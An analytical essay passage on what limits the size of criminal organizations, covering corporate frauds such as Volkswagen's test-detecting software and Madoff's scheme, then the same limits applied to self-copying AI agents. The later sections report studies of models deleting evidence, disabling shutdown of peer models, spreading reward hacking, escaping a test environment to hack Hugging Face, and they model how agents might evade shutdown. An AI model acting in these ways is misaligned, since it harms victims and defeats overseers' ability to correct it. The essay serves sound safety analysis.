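| North Korea's hackers | State agency | Ownership | The whole country | Yes | Yes | The government, with outside launderers |

Every organization in the table controlled some territory and either had help from officials or operated in a place the state did not fully control. But the table includes only organizations that grew large, so it cannot show how often these conditions lead to growth. To find out, we would also need to look at places where the conditions existed and no large organization appeared.

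High margins alone seem to predict little about how large criminal organizations grow. The Netherlands is the main entry point for cocaine and heroin into Europe, but Reuter and Tonry describe its organized crime problem as modest, which they attribute to a well-run state.

A single police force makes a monopoly possible, but someone still has to organize it. No other agency competed with New York's police in gambling enforcement in 1950, yet the ring around Harry Gross consisted mostly of small bookmakers.

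The evidence is better on what happens when official favour ends. Miami's syndicate had to give up a share of its business after state raids began, the yakuza shrank after lawful businesses stopped serving them, and the Prince Group lost its chairman and its bank within months of the American charges. Other things changed in each case, such as Miami's bookmakers losing their racing news. These reversals suggest that large criminal organizations often need official tolerance to stay large, but they do not show that tolerance made them grow.

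### Do these cases refute the theory?

Reuter claimed only that illegality makes a business smaller than it would otherwise be, so criminal organizations with thousands of members do not by themselves prove him wrong. North Korea's hackers and the yakuza before 1992 escaped many of the problems that illegality usually causes. Most of the other organizations were not single businesses, so Paoli's distinction between a criminal organization and the businesses its members run applies to them.

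We could explain away any large organization by searching until we found a corrupt official, so we should say in advance what would count against the theory. One example would be a single illegal firm with thousands of employees that lasted for decades under several honest police agencies, without a lawful company to hide behind. None of the organizations in the table fits that description.

Skaperdas describes about ten groups in Colombia's cocaine trade that often handled everything from contact with coca growers to wholesale distribution abroad, far more integration than Reuter had seen in other drug trades. The groups cooperated in the Medellín and Cali cartels. Pablo Escobar, who led the Medellín cartel, settled disputes and collected "war taxes" from cocaine shippers.

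The Medellín cartel grew rich while the United States was pressing Colombia to suppress it, which suggests that very high margins and violence can sometimes make up for a hostile state. But Escobar attacked the government directly, and the fight destroyed his cartel. The Cali cartel bribed officials instead, and a former campaign manager said its money had helped elect more than 70 members of Colombia's Congress in 1994. It broke up after the payments became public, and Mexican groups took over much of the smuggling into the United States.

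## Why can wrongdoing inside a lawful company grow so much larger?

A registered company that breaks the law starts with almost everything an illegal enterprise lacks, including credit, enforceable contracts, a protected brand and open hiring. Customers trust it because most companies like it are honest. It can grow as large as a lawful company before anyone breaks a law, and stay that size as long as the wrongdoing remains hidden.

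A lawful company also has much less to hide. An illegal bookmaker has to hide his whole business from the police, while a car maker that cheats on a test has to hide only the cheating. In the simple model of size, every member could expose the group. In a lawful company, mainly the people who know about the crime can expose it, while everyone else adds to profit at little extra risk.

Corporate wrongdoing takes three main forms. A company may run a real business and break the law in one part of it, as Volkswagen did with its diesel engines. It may sell something that does not exist, as Bernard Madoff's investment fund did. Or it may give other criminals a lawful channel for their money, either as a front they set up or as a genuine bank that accepts them as customers.

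### Volkswagen's test software

In 2006 Volkswagen engineers were designing a diesel engine for the United States, which was about to tighten its limits on nitrogen oxides. Their supervisors realized they could not meet the limits with a car that enough Americans would buy. Regulators tested cars on rollers, using a published pattern of speeds, so the engineers wrote software that recognized the pattern. The software let the emissions controls work properly during a test but turned them down on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*.

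Volkswagen admitted in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement* that some engineers objected to the software in the autumn of 2006, and that the head of engine development told them to go ahead and not to get caught. In 2012 engineers suspected that parts were failing because some cars stayed in test mode on the road. When they explained this to two senior supervisors, both told them to destroy the document they had used to describe the software. One of the supervisors later approved a change that helped the software detect tests by checking whether anyone was turning the steering wheel.

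Nobody has published a full count of who knew. The plea agreement describes six supervisors, and about 40 employees deleted files as the company prepared to confess. An engineering contractor, IAV, also helped build the software and agreed to pay a $35 million penalty, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Volkswagen*. Volkswagen had about 600,000 employees, so even if 200 knew, that would be only one in 3,000.

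The rest of the company built, advertised and sold about 590,000 of these cars in the United States without needing to know about the software. The Justice Department alleged that a Volkswagen company also helped finance sales, and that federally insured banks bought securities backed by some of the car loans. Banks were putting up money against cars that the company could not legally have sold, which they would not do for a drug dealer's goods.

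The scheme lasted more than nine years. In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University found high emissions by testing the cars on the road, where the software did not detect a test. Volkswagen employees then gave regulators false explanations for over a year, until the regulators threatened not to approve the 2016 models. In August 2015 an employee told California officials, against instructions, that the cars behaved differently during tests. Volkswagen pleaded guilty in 2017.

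### Madoff's invented trades

Bernard Madoff's New York firm had a real business trading shares. On a separate floor, a small staff produced statements for his investment clients that listed trades he had never made. When clients withdrew money, he paid them with other clients' deposits, an arrangement known as a Ponzi scheme. By the time the FBI arrested him in December 2008, the statements showed nearly $65 billion. Clients had lost $17 billion to $20 billion of the money they put in.

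Madoff's firm had around 200 employees. Fifteen people, including Madoff, were convicted or pleaded guilty, some only on charges of tax offences or falsifying records. Madoff said the fraud began in the early 1990s, and prosecutors said it began earlier, so it ran for at least 16 years.

Madoff's lawful business let his fraud grow so large. He had chaired the Nasdaq stock exchange, and investment funds sent him billions of dollars from people who had never met him. He kept clients' money at JPMorgan Chase, which paid $1.7 billion in 2014 for failing to report its suspicions. His auditor had only one active accountant but still produced the paperwork clients expected.

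A Ponzi scheme has a limit that Volkswagen did not face, because the scheme's debts grow even when nobody joins. If a fund owes $10 billion and reports a 10% annual return, it owes $19.5 billion after seven years, although it has earned nothing. Madoff's scheme failed when the financial crisis led clients to ask to withdraw about $7 billion that he did not have. He confessed to his sons, who reported him.

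Since 2000, the financial analyst Harry Markopolos had been warning the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American investment firms. The SEC's inspector general later found that its staff had never checked with an independent party whether the trades took place.

### Banks and exchanges that let criminals in

TD Bank, then the tenth-largest bank in the United States, pleaded guilty in October 2024 to charges that included conspiring to launder money. Prosecutors said that three laundering groups had moved more than $670 million through its accounts between 2019 and 2023. One launderer, Da Ying Sze, moved over $470 million, much of it in cash he brought to branches, and gave employees gift cards worth more than $57,000. Five employees helped another group send about $39 million to Colombia.

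Other employees noticed, and when one asked how Sze's transactions were not money laundering, a colleague replied that they certainly were. But managers had limited spending on controls, and between January 2018 and April 2024 the bank did not monitor 92% of its transaction volume, or about $18.3 trillion. The three groups' money would have made up at most about one dollar in 27,000 of that total. The scheme ended because police investigated the launderers and followed their money to the bank.

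A cryptocurrency exchange can offer criminals a similar service. In February 2025 the company behind OKX, one of the largest exchanges, pleaded guilty to running an unlicensed money transmitting business in the United States. OKX officially barred American customers, but prosecutors said it had sought them out for years and that at least one employee advised a customer to give false details. They also said people had used the exchange for more than $5 billion in suspicious transactions and criminal proceeds. OKX replied that past gaps in its controls had let in a small number of American customers. It added that the government had alleged no harm to customers and had charged no employees.

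### Who finds out

Judging by the records, the groups that knew about the crimes at Volkswagen and Madoff's firm may have been no larger than Conti's payroll of 87 people. Most people at both companies were doing ordinary jobs. It therefore matters a great deal who can discover the crime and what they gain by reporting it.

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds that came to light between 1996 and 2004 at American companies with more than $750 million in assets. All had led to shareholder lawsuits. The researchers read about 800 news articles on each case to find out who first exposed it, then set aside the cases the company's own leadership had revealed, which left 152.

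Employees exposed 17% of these frauds, more than any other group. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, exposed 14.5%, and journalists and industry regulators 13% each. Auditors found only 10.5% and the SEC 7%. Giving more weight to frauds with larger fines and settlements raises journalists' share to nearly a quarter.

An employee often learns of a fraud by doing his job, but he has little reason to report it. Among the employees who gave their names when reporting fraud, 82% said that they had lost their jobs, quit under pressure or had their duties changed significantly. A gang member under arrest can trade information for a lighter sentence, but an innocent employee has no such incentive and may lose his career.

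American law gives some employees a financial reason to report fraud. Someone who reports a fraud against the government can receive 15% to 30% of the money the government recovers. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where the government pays many of the bills, compared with 14% in other industries. The difference remained after they controlled for other features of the industry. Employees in their sample who won a share of the recovered money received an average of $46.7 million.

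These rewards make a large fraud riskier to run than a small one. Suppose reporting a fraud would cost an employee $750,000 in lost pay, and he has a 30% chance of winning 15% of whatever the government recovers. On average, he gains only if the government would recover more than about $17 million. So, at least where the law pays for information, corporate crime resembles criminal enterprise in that growth makes exposure more likely.

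Auditors have a weaker incentive to expose fraud because the company they check also pays them. Half of those who exposed a client's fraud lost the client within about a year, compared with about 15% of those who did not expose their client's fraud. Stricter duties seem to help. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s and a new auditing standard in 2002, auditors' share of the frauds exposed rose from 6% to 24%. But a new law protecting employees from retaliation had no measurable effect.

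Short sellers earn more from exposing a large fraud than a small one, so they have good reason to look for large ones. But they may be accused of spreading lies to make money. In February 2019 Germany's financial regulator banned new bets against the payments company Wirecard for two months, and it later filed a complaint against journalists who had reported on the company. In June 2020 Wirecard's auditor refused to approve its accounts. Wirecard then admitted that €1.9 billion in cash probably did not exist, and filed for insolvency.

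### How much fraud stays hidden

*How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) uses the collapse of Arthur Andersen to estimate how many frauds go undetected, which a study of exposed frauds alone cannot show. The firm audited about a fifth of large American listed companies, including Enron, an energy company whose accounting fraud became public in late 2001. Andersen's other clients immediately came under suspicion and had to find new auditors, who had good reason to examine the books closely.

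The researchers started from a simple relationship:

share of companies committing fraud = share caught ÷ chance that a fraud is caught.

They could observe the share of companies caught committing fraud, but not the chance that a fraud would be caught. To estimate that chance, they assumed that Andersen's clients had been no more dishonest than other companies before the collapse, and that scrutiny afterwards exposed all of those clients' frauds. The fraud rate among Andersen's clients would then be the true rate, and comparing it with the lower rate among other companies would show what share of frauds ordinary scrutiny finds. They counted only misconduct that began before December 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003.

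The published results imply that 51 of the 353 former Andersen clients (14.4%) had to correct their accounts for more than clerical errors, compared with 117 of the 2,404 other companies (4.9%). Dividing 4.9 by 14.4 gives about 0.34, so ordinary scrutiny seemed to find only a third of such problems. For frauds that auditors had exposed, the figure was 0.29, though from only 21 cases. The study's best estimate combines these two measures and puts the chance of detection at 33%, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 45%.

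In an average year, 3.4% of large companies were committing a securities fraud that later came to light. If only about a third of frauds are detected, the true share was about 10%. Earlier research had put it between 10% and 18%, according to the University of Toronto's *Two out of three corporate frauds go undetected, research finds*.

Two comparisons support the assumption about Andersen's clients. Before 2001, they showed no more signs of fraud overall than other companies did, although one study found more aggressive accounting at clients of its Houston office. In 2004–2006, after the extra scrutiny had faded, investigators caught former Andersen clients at about the same rate as other companies. If the scrutiny missed some frauds, the hidden share is larger than the estimate.

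Other problems could make the estimate too high. New auditors who feared being blamed may have insisted on corrections that others would have let pass, so part of the gap could reflect stricter judgment. The 10% figure also applies a detection rate based on accounting problems to a broader class of securities fraud. The researchers' own rate for that class was 47%, which would put the share of companies at about 7%. They thought 47% was too high, because new auditors had little chance of finding frauds outside the accounts. Nearly all the cases were allegations that ended in settlements, without a court deciding whether anyone had meant to deceive.

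An earlier draft, *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2014), gave different estimates, putting detection at one in four and the share of companies committing fraud at one in seven. All of these figures suggest that most corporate fraud goes undetected, but they are too uncertain to show whether the yearly rate is nearer 7% or 14%.

Dyck and colleagues estimate that fraud costs American listed companies 1.6% of their value each year, or $830 billion in 2021. That is about a thousand times what ransomware victims paid worldwide in 2025, though it measures lost share value rather than ransoms. The 2021 figure assumes that fraud was as common then as it was around 2000.

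### When the company itself is lost

A jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice in 2002, and clients left the firm, whose business depended on trust. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction in 2005, but the firm had already collapsed. Most of its roughly 85,000 employees had had nothing to do with Enron.

Volkswagen was far less vulnerable because it sold cars that people still wanted. *Volkswagen pleads guilty in US diesel emissions scandal* (Associated Press, 2017) noted that the cost would bankrupt many companies, but that Volkswagen had $33 billion in cash. Exposure is more dangerous for a company that depends on a licence or on customers' trust than for one with factories and a popular product.

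Closing a large company also punishes employees, customers and lenders who knew nothing of the wrongdoing, which gives prosecutors a reason to settle. Regulators can instead limit the company's growth. As part of TD Bank's settlement, they barred its American retail banks from growing beyond $434 billion in assets. They imposed this limit after TD was caught, whereas an illegal enterprise limits its own size to avoid being caught.

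### Do fines exceed the gains?

Critics of corporate fines argue that companies treat them as a cost of doing business. If the chance of being caught is one in three, a company that cares only about money will be deterred only if the penalty is more than three times the gain. OKX gave up about $420 million, mostly fees from American customers, and paid a further fine of $84 million, so its total penalty was about 1.2 times the amount it gave up. At one-in-three odds, it would have expected to lose about 40 cents for every dollar it made. Those odds come from large listed companies and may not apply to a cryptocurrency exchange, but the penalty would have been too small to deter such a company at any odds below about 83%.

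Volkswagen's American penalties and compensation must have exceeded any plausible profit on the cars involved, even though its criminal fine also looks lenient. Sentencing guidelines gave a range of $17 billion to $34 billion, and the company paid $2.8 billion. Prosecutors had taken 20% off the bottom of the range for cooperation and then subtracted $11 billion that Volkswagen was already paying to car owners and an environmental fund. With the civil settlements, the American total came to about $20 billion, or $34,000 for each car, which was more than the price of a new diesel Jetta.

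The result was less severe elsewhere. Volkswagen had installed the software in about 11 million cars worldwide, and Ara's *Four former Volkswagen executives sentenced in Germany for Dieselgate* (2025) put the total cost at more than $33 billion, or about $3,000 a car. That was probably more than the company earned on an ordinary car, but not well over three times as much.

TD Bank paid about $3.1 billion, more than four times the amount the three groups had laundered and far more than it could have earned in fees from them. But the bank had also underspent on controls for years, and nobody has published a reliable estimate of how much that saved.

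Exposure costs a company more than fines. Dyck and colleagues used an earlier estimate that a company loses 25% of its share value when a fraud comes to light. With a one-in-three chance of exposure, shareholders should expect a fraud to cost them about 8% of the company's value, so most frauds are probably not worth the risk to them.

The managers who decide to commit fraud bear little of that cost. Suppose a manager owns 0.1% of a $10 billion company and can earn a $1 million bonus by hiding a loss. The expected fall in the share price costs shareholders about $830 million, but he bears only $830,000 of that. He comes out ahead unless he also fears losing his job or going to prison. A larger fine on the company would raise his cost only slightly, since other shareholders would pay 99.9% of it.

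Punishing managers directly has proved slow. In May 2025 a German court convicted four former Volkswagen managers of fraud. DW reported that two received prison sentences, including four and a half years for a former head of diesel development, and two received suspended sentences. *Ex-Volkswagen Execs Sentenced for Dieselgate Fraud in Germany* (Mexico Business News) reported that the verdicts were not yet final and that the court had suspended the case against the former chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, because of his health. *Noch ein VW-Dieselprozess* (Rhein-Zeitung, 2026) reported that a fifth criminal trial, with six defendants, opened in November 2026, more than 11 years after the scandal broke.

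Managers may also pay for little of the damage themselves. Volkswagen agreed to accept €4.1 million from Rupert Stadler, the former head of its subsidiary Audi, towards damage of about €300 million. A court ruled in October 2026 that the shareholders' approval of the deal was invalid, according to MOZ's *Gericht kippt Volkswagens Deal mit früherem Audi-Chef*.

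## Which of these limits would bind an AI agent that ignores the law?

In the corporate frauds that Dyck and colleagues studied, employees exposed more cases than any other group did, and a gang's main weakness is members who talk to the police. An AI agent that could run many copies of itself would need few or no human employees. It would escape some of the limits on illegal businesses but have expenses and weaknesses that a human gang does not.

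### Unconstrained, untethered and self-sovereign agents

An AI agent is unconstrained if it pursues its goal without regard to the law or its developer's rules. It is untethered if nobody can in practice trace its acts to an accountable person or organization. A gang's hacking agent may be unconstrained, but police can still find the gang by tracing the server the agent runs on. An agent that does honest online work and keeps its money in a cryptocurrency wallet with no known owner is untethered, but it may break no law.

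The law mostly threatens people. If an agent works for a criminal, police can arrest the criminal, who has as much reason to fear prison as any bookmaker. If no person controls the agent, the authorities can only shut it down or take its money.

An agent might also support itself. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses that term for a persistent AI system that obtains and spends the resources it needs to keep running, and that can plan, decide and act online without ongoing human involvement. It must also be able to move or copy itself, so that no single party can easily switch it off, and to adapt its methods as conditions change.

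Qu and colleagues describe four levels of independence. At level 1, a person supplies the accounts and computing power and can stop the agent by cutting them off. A level 2 agent covers its own costs, but its host can still shut it down however much money it has. A level 3 agent can start new copies on other hosts faster than anyone removes them, and a level 4 agent can also test and install changes to its own methods. In April 2026, they thought no agent had become fully self-sovereign. The nearest examples included Truth Terminal, a chatbot with its own social media account and cryptocurrency wallet.

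A self-sovereign agent may still have ties to a person. Qu and colleagues describe arrangements in which copies of an agent share a wallet with their developer or pay the developer part of their surplus. They expect these arrangements to appear before fully independent agents do, because developers can profit from them. Such payments would give investigators a person to look for.

### Staff that need only compute

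A criminal has to pay employees for their risk and loyalty as well as their time, and a gang that recruits from one neighbourhood may have to raise everyone's pay to attract one more member. An AI agent that copies itself has to pay only for compute, the processing hardware and time each copy runs on. The copies are already trained, and each additional one costs no more than the last unless the agent buys enough compute to raise the market price.

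Some highly skilled work has become very cheap. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by the AI Security Institute, a British government body, describes tests on a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). The quickest attempt took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of compute (Thesis9, *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?*, 2026). The institute put the median cost at $168.

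The AI Security Institute estimated that people would need 20 hours to break into an earlier, easier network. Kaspersky found median pay of $4,000 a month for reverse engineers in dark web job ads. At that rate, 20 hours of work costs about $500, three times the median cost for Astra on the harder network.

Criminals would usually face harder conditions than the model did in these tests. The institute had switched off the model's safeguards, so a criminal would have to get round them or find an equally capable model without them. No security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. Even so, cheap expertise from a model would ease the shortage of skilled recruits.

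AI agents are less dependable at some other kinds of work. Qu and colleagues cite a 2025 benchmark in which leading agents successfully completed only 2.5% of freelance projects. Models have improved a lot since then, but a small early mistake can still spoil a long job.

AI agents still need people for physical work, and they can already hire them through a platform called RentaHuman. Qu and colleagues imagine an agent that recruits people to distribute drugs. Those recruits would want extra pay for the risk and could talk to the police, though they might know their employer only as an online account.

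### Would copies inform on one another?

A jailed gang member informs to get a lighter sentence, but an AI copy facing deletion has no sentence to shorten. If it shares the group's goal, it also has no reason to help the police. However, AI models sometimes report wrongdoing without any reward.

In 2025 Anthropic tested its model Claude Opus 4 in simulations where users did something seriously wrong and the instructions encouraged the model to take initiative. Radical Compliance's *Uh-Oh* quotes Anthropic's finding that the model often took bold action, such as locking users out of systems or emailing the media and police. *Your AI Assistant Might Rat You Out* reports that nearly all the models tested in SnitchBench contacted the authorities when they had evidence of fraud and an email tool.

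Models were much less likely to raise the alarm in a later test. In *I must delete the evidence*, Rivasseau (2026) gave 16 models a fictional job monitoring a company's messages, with instructions to obey the chief executive and protect profits. An employee finds evidence of fraud, goes to confront the chief executive, and then writes that he is trapped and bleeding in the basement. The chief executive tells the agent to delete the employee's messages.

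Rivasseau ran the scenario ten times with each of 16 models. The models deleted evidence in 105 of the 160 runs, refused without calling for help in 39, and tried to raise the alarm in 16. GPT-5.2 accounted for ten of those 16. Twelve models deleted evidence in at least half of their runs, and the other four never did. Anthropic has also described simulations in which agents helped users commit fraud.

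Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argued in *AI-Enabled Coups* that AI could remove an old check on people who want to seize power. Seizing power has required help from many people, such as soldiers and officials, who could refuse. A leader who could replace them with obedient AI systems would not need their consent.

The argument applies to crime too. A Volkswagen employee eventually disobeyed instructions and told regulators about the emissions software. A boss who wants to staff such a scheme with AI needs only one capable model that complies, because he can copy it. Rivasseau's results suggest that several such models were available in early 2026.

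The law offers little help to an agent that reports a crime. *Whistleblowing and the machine* (2026) points out that a European Union directive protects people who report breaches of the law. It is unclear whether the directive also protects someone who sets up an automated system to make the report.

Models may protect each other. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* found that all the models tested sometimes acted to protect another model, for example by disabling a shutdown process, although nobody had given them that goal.

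### How cheating spreads among agents

The best evidence on how agents react to each other's misconduct comes from *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), which reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents solved programming problems in which one of the tests of their code was faulty. An agent could honestly fail the test or report it, or it could break its instructions by writing code that tricked the test.

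In one experiment, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Cheating still spread when the cheats were rejected. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw them cheated too. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

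Honest agents could slow the spread of cheating by posting a warning. When a team had one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 did after one warning, and two did after a second warning. Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see that a cheat had been accepted.

Cheating on a programming test is much less serious than fraud, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The cheating also did not always last, since all 3,055 agents followed the rule when the networks moved on to a second problem. Still, the results suggest that a group of agents could drift into misconduct that few of them would start alone. They also suggest that a criminal should worry about using a model that tends to report what it sees.

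### Evidence from a captured copy

Police might not need a copy of an AI agent to inform, because they may be able to read its records. Strange Attractor's *AIs as Whistleblowers* argues that whistleblowing is unnecessary when a misaligned AI causes the trouble, since people can inspect and correct it directly. That could change if AI systems learn to resist correction.

In an earlier example, each member of a group had a 10% chance of arrest a year and half of those arrested talked, which made the best size about 19. If the members are copies, and the records of any captured copy lead police to all the others, the best size falls to nine or ten.

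An agent can reduce this danger by telling each copy as little as possible about the rest. This secrecy should hamper it less than it would a human gang, because copies can already work on separate servers. They lose some efficiency, though, if they cannot share what they learn.

### Agreements with copies and with strangers

Human partners need a way to enforce their agreements because each can gain by cheating the other. If copies of an AI agent share one goal and one wallet, a copy gains nothing by taking money from another. Such a group could run several stages of an illegal trade itself, which Reuter seldom saw drug dealers do. In Coase's terms, organizing work inside the business now costs less, so the business should grow.

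But copies of one model may not pursue the same goal. In Vaid's experiments, a model that rarely cheated alone cheated in nearly every case after seeing a teammate do it successfully. Copies with different instructions or memories might also come into conflict. If each copy keeps its own earnings, as some of the agents Qu and colleagues describe would, the copies are close to being separate businesses and again need a way to settle disputes.

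An agent that trades with strangers, like any other criminal, benefits from being honest only if the relationship is likely enough to continue. An agent that can move between hosts might expect to stay in business long enough, but its supplier cannot easily check this. The agent has no relatives to vouch for it, and a copy would make a poor hostage because the other copies could carry on without it. To threaten a debtor with violence, it would have to hire someone.

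An AI agent that ignores the law could leave a deposit or use escrow, as other anonymous traders do. It could also tell customers that ten accounts belong to the same agent, so that cheating through one would damage its reputation on all ten. Customers would have more reason to trust it, but police could then close all ten accounts after exposing one.

### Running costs and the pull of crime

An agent has to pay for compute whenever it runs. According to Qu and colleagues, it can support itself if

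expected revenue ≥ inference + tools + cloud servers + transaction fees + retries.

Inference here means running the model, and retries are the cost of failed attempts. Qu and colleagues cite an agent that published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, and a model that can cost as little as a dollar an hour to run. At that price, running an agent around the clock would cost $168 a week, leaving about $32 of the blog income for everything else.

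A human criminal who fears the police can stop work and live on his savings. An agent could save money by shutting down and leaving its files in storage, but a person or another program would have to restart it.

Dean Ball (2026), who writes about AI policy in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, expects self-sovereign agents to compete for online gig work until it pays them barely enough to cover these costs and keep running. Crime sometimes pays better, so Ball guesses that many of them will commit it or help others to. They might search personal data for embarrassing secrets.

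Cheap copying makes this outcome more likely. Suppose a task pays $10 and costs an agent $4 in compute. Agents can profitably add copies until competition drives the price close to $4. An honest deal then earns almost no profit, so a platform that bans an agent for cheating takes away almost nothing. Under the condition for repeated dealing, nearly any gain from cheating is then larger than the value of staying honest.

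But competition can make crime less profitable. If agents can cheaply copy themselves to do honest work, they can do the same to commit fraud, and the copies would compete for a limited number of victims. The price of access to hacked company networks has already fallen sharply for a similar reason. Some crimes might pay no better than gig work.

An agent's training might also keep it honest even when crime pays more. Qu and colleagues think good training can greatly reduce the risk but not remove it, because an agent may slowly drift towards whatever earns money. Ball is very unsure how much crime to expect and thinks it will depend partly on the law. Ball thinks a complete ban on self-sovereign agents would shut them out of lawful work and push them towards crime, much as the war on drugs made the drug trade worse. But a ban could leave fewer agents able to support themselves, so total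 crime might fall.

### Growing without loans and outliving a founder

A lawbreaking agent would have as much trouble getting a bank loan as a bookmaker does, but it could expand in much smaller steps than the owner of a numbers bank. If a copy costs $168 a week to run and earns twice that, in two weeks it can save enough to run a new copy for two weeks. At that rate, one copy could become 1,024 after 20 weeks, if there were enough work at the same price.

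A group of copies also doesn't have to end when its founder dies or goes to prison. According to Qu and colleagues, it can persist if it starts new copies faster than hosts take them down. But even a group that meets this condition can die out while it is small. Suppose hosts remove copies at a rate of 0.2 per copy per week, and each copy starts new ones at a rate of 0.3 per week. A group that begins with one copy has a two-in-three chance of eventually dying out. If it begins with ten, the chance is below 2%, as long as hosts remove copies independently of one another.

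The business would still be hard to sell, because a buyer could not rule out that the seller had kept a copy and would compete with him.

### The size model applied to copies

In the simple model of size, each of n members brings in profit v and has a chance q of exposing the group during the year. The model treats these risks as independent, which is less realistic for copies. They have the same flaws, so police who find one weakness may be able to catch them all, as they did when they broke into encrypted phone networks. If s is the chance that this happens during the year, expected profit becomes

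v · n · (1 − q)^n · (1 − s).

The last factor lowers expected profit by the same proportion for any number of copies, so it does not change the best size. With q at 5% and s at 30%, the best size is still about 20, but a group of that size has a 25% chance of getting through the year, compared with 36% without the shared flaw.

If the shared flaw is the only danger, q is zero and the group has no best size. It would last a little over three years on average whether it had ten copies or 10,000, so it could keep growing until it ran out of profitable work. In practice, growth might raise s and so become dangerous again, because a large group gives investigators more to study and more reason to look for a flaw.

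Victims and payments can also expose a group. Suppose each transaction has a 0.01% chance of exposing the group, whichever copy handles it. The table shows expected yearly profit as a multiple of the profit from one transaction.

| Transactions a year | Chance of a year without exposure | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 90% | 905 |
| 10,000 | 37% | 3,679 |
| 20,000 | 14% | 2,706 |
| 40,000 | 2% | 732 |

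The best volume is about 10,000 transactions a year, however many copies share the work. Ten copies that each handle 1,000 transactions run the same total risk as 1,000 copies that each handle ten. This cap directly limits turnover and the number of victims, whereas the original model limited the number of people in the group.

Nobody has measured the real risk, and it must vary with the crime. A hacked hospital is far more likely to call the police than someone who has lost $20 to an online scam. If each crime carried a 1% risk, the best number to commit would be only about 100 a year.

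A patient criminal could earn more in the long run by working slowly, but an agent has to work fast enough to cover its running costs. If it makes $5 per transaction and spends $8,760 a year on compute, it needs 1,752 transactions a year to break even. If each transaction carries a 0.01% risk of exposure, the agent has a 16% chance of being exposed each year at that pace. To earn the most before it is caught, it would have to carry out about 6,500 transactions a year.

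### Who gave the orders in 2026?

People directed most of the AI-run crime that researchers documented in 2026, and they often made their victims pay for the compute. In October, the security company Symantec described an agent built to carry out up to 100,000 actions without human approval, including stealing passwords and installing software to mine cryptocurrency. The agent's human operators set its goal and ran it on AI models hijacked from other people (Poireault, 2026, *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks*). Symantec captured the agent's instructions with a decoy that did not carry out the attacks, so the case does not show how well the agent worked.

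The security company Sysdig recorded a similar case on June 12, when an attacker ran an automated hacking tool on a model that someone had left open to the internet. Researchers have found about 175,000 exposed installations of Ollama, a program for running AI models, in more than 130 countries.

Some criminals sell stolen access to AI. Techzine describes one such campaign, Operation Bizarre Bazaar, in which decoys recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026. Three linked groups or individuals found exposed AI systems, checked that they worked and made money from them. According to SecurityWeek's *LLMs Hijacked, Monetized in ‘Operation Bizarre Bazaar’*, the criminals resold access and used the systems to get at companies' data.

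An agent that steals compute avoids the bill, but each theft creates another victim who may notice and call the police.

As Ball recounts, OpenAI's agents exploited flaws in the company's internal testing environment, reached the internet and broke into the networks of the AI company Hugging Face. No human knew about or approved the break-in. The agents ran on OpenAI's own compute, so the company could have switched them off. They did not copy themselves elsewhere or look for other compute, so Ball calls them rogue but not truly sovereign. OpenAI has said that Astra was not involved.

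### The limits compared

The table compares an unconstrained agent that runs many copies of itself online with a human gang in the same trade. The ratings are judgments, because most of these effects have not yet appeared in a real business run by AI.

| Limit | Effect of using copies | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiting and wages | Removed | Copies need only compute, though physical work still needs people |
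| Shortage of skills | Weakened | Some expert work is now very cheap, if the model will do it |
| Members who inform | Weakened | A criminal can choose a model that complies, but police may read a captured copy's records |
| Disputes inside the business | Weakened | Copies may share a goal and a wallet, but they can also diverge |
| Agreements with strangers | Unchanged | The agent still has no court and needs deposits, escrow or a reputation |
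| Advertising | Unchanged | A well-known name still attracts police |
| Lack of loans | Weakened | No bank will lend, but each new copy costs little |
| Running costs | Stronger | The agent cannot keep working without paying for compute or stealing it |
| Loss of the founder | Removed | Copies can carry on, if they control their own money and can move between hosts |
| Exposure through victims and payments | Unchanged | Every crime can leave evidence, whichever copy commits it |
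| A single failure that exposes everyone | Stronger | Copies have the same flaws |

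## What would such an agent still need from the lawful economy?

An AI agent that uses copies of itself as staff has no payroll, but every copy needs compute, and lawful companies own most of it. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) treat the need for compute as a hard limit on any agent, whatever its goal. More compute lets an agent run more copies and reason for longer. Without any, it can do nothing, and they compare its files in that state to DNA in a test tube. The authorities may be able to control what an agent can buy even if they can find nobody to arrest.

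### What it has to buy

| Input | Who supplies it | Usual checks today |
|---|---|---|
| Rented compute | A few very large cloud companies and many small ones | An account and a working means of payment |
| Hardware | Few makers of advanced AI chips, but many resellers | Export rules on some advanced chips, little on ordinary sales |
| Electricity | Usually one or a few local companies | A billing account |
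| Payment | Two main card networks, thousands of banks, many cryptocurrency services | Banks must identify customers, but anyone can create a private cryptocurrency wallet |
| Online accounts | Many websites | Passwords, phone numbers and tests meant to keep programs out |
| Legal identity | Company registries in each country or state | Often an address and a contact, but not always the owner |
| Human help | Almost anyone | Whatever the hiring website asks for |

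These counts are rough, and an agent would have fewer suppliers to choose from, because many would refuse a customer they could not identify. An agent that rents compute doesn't need to buy hardware or electricity, so the checks on those purchases matter only if it wants its own machines.

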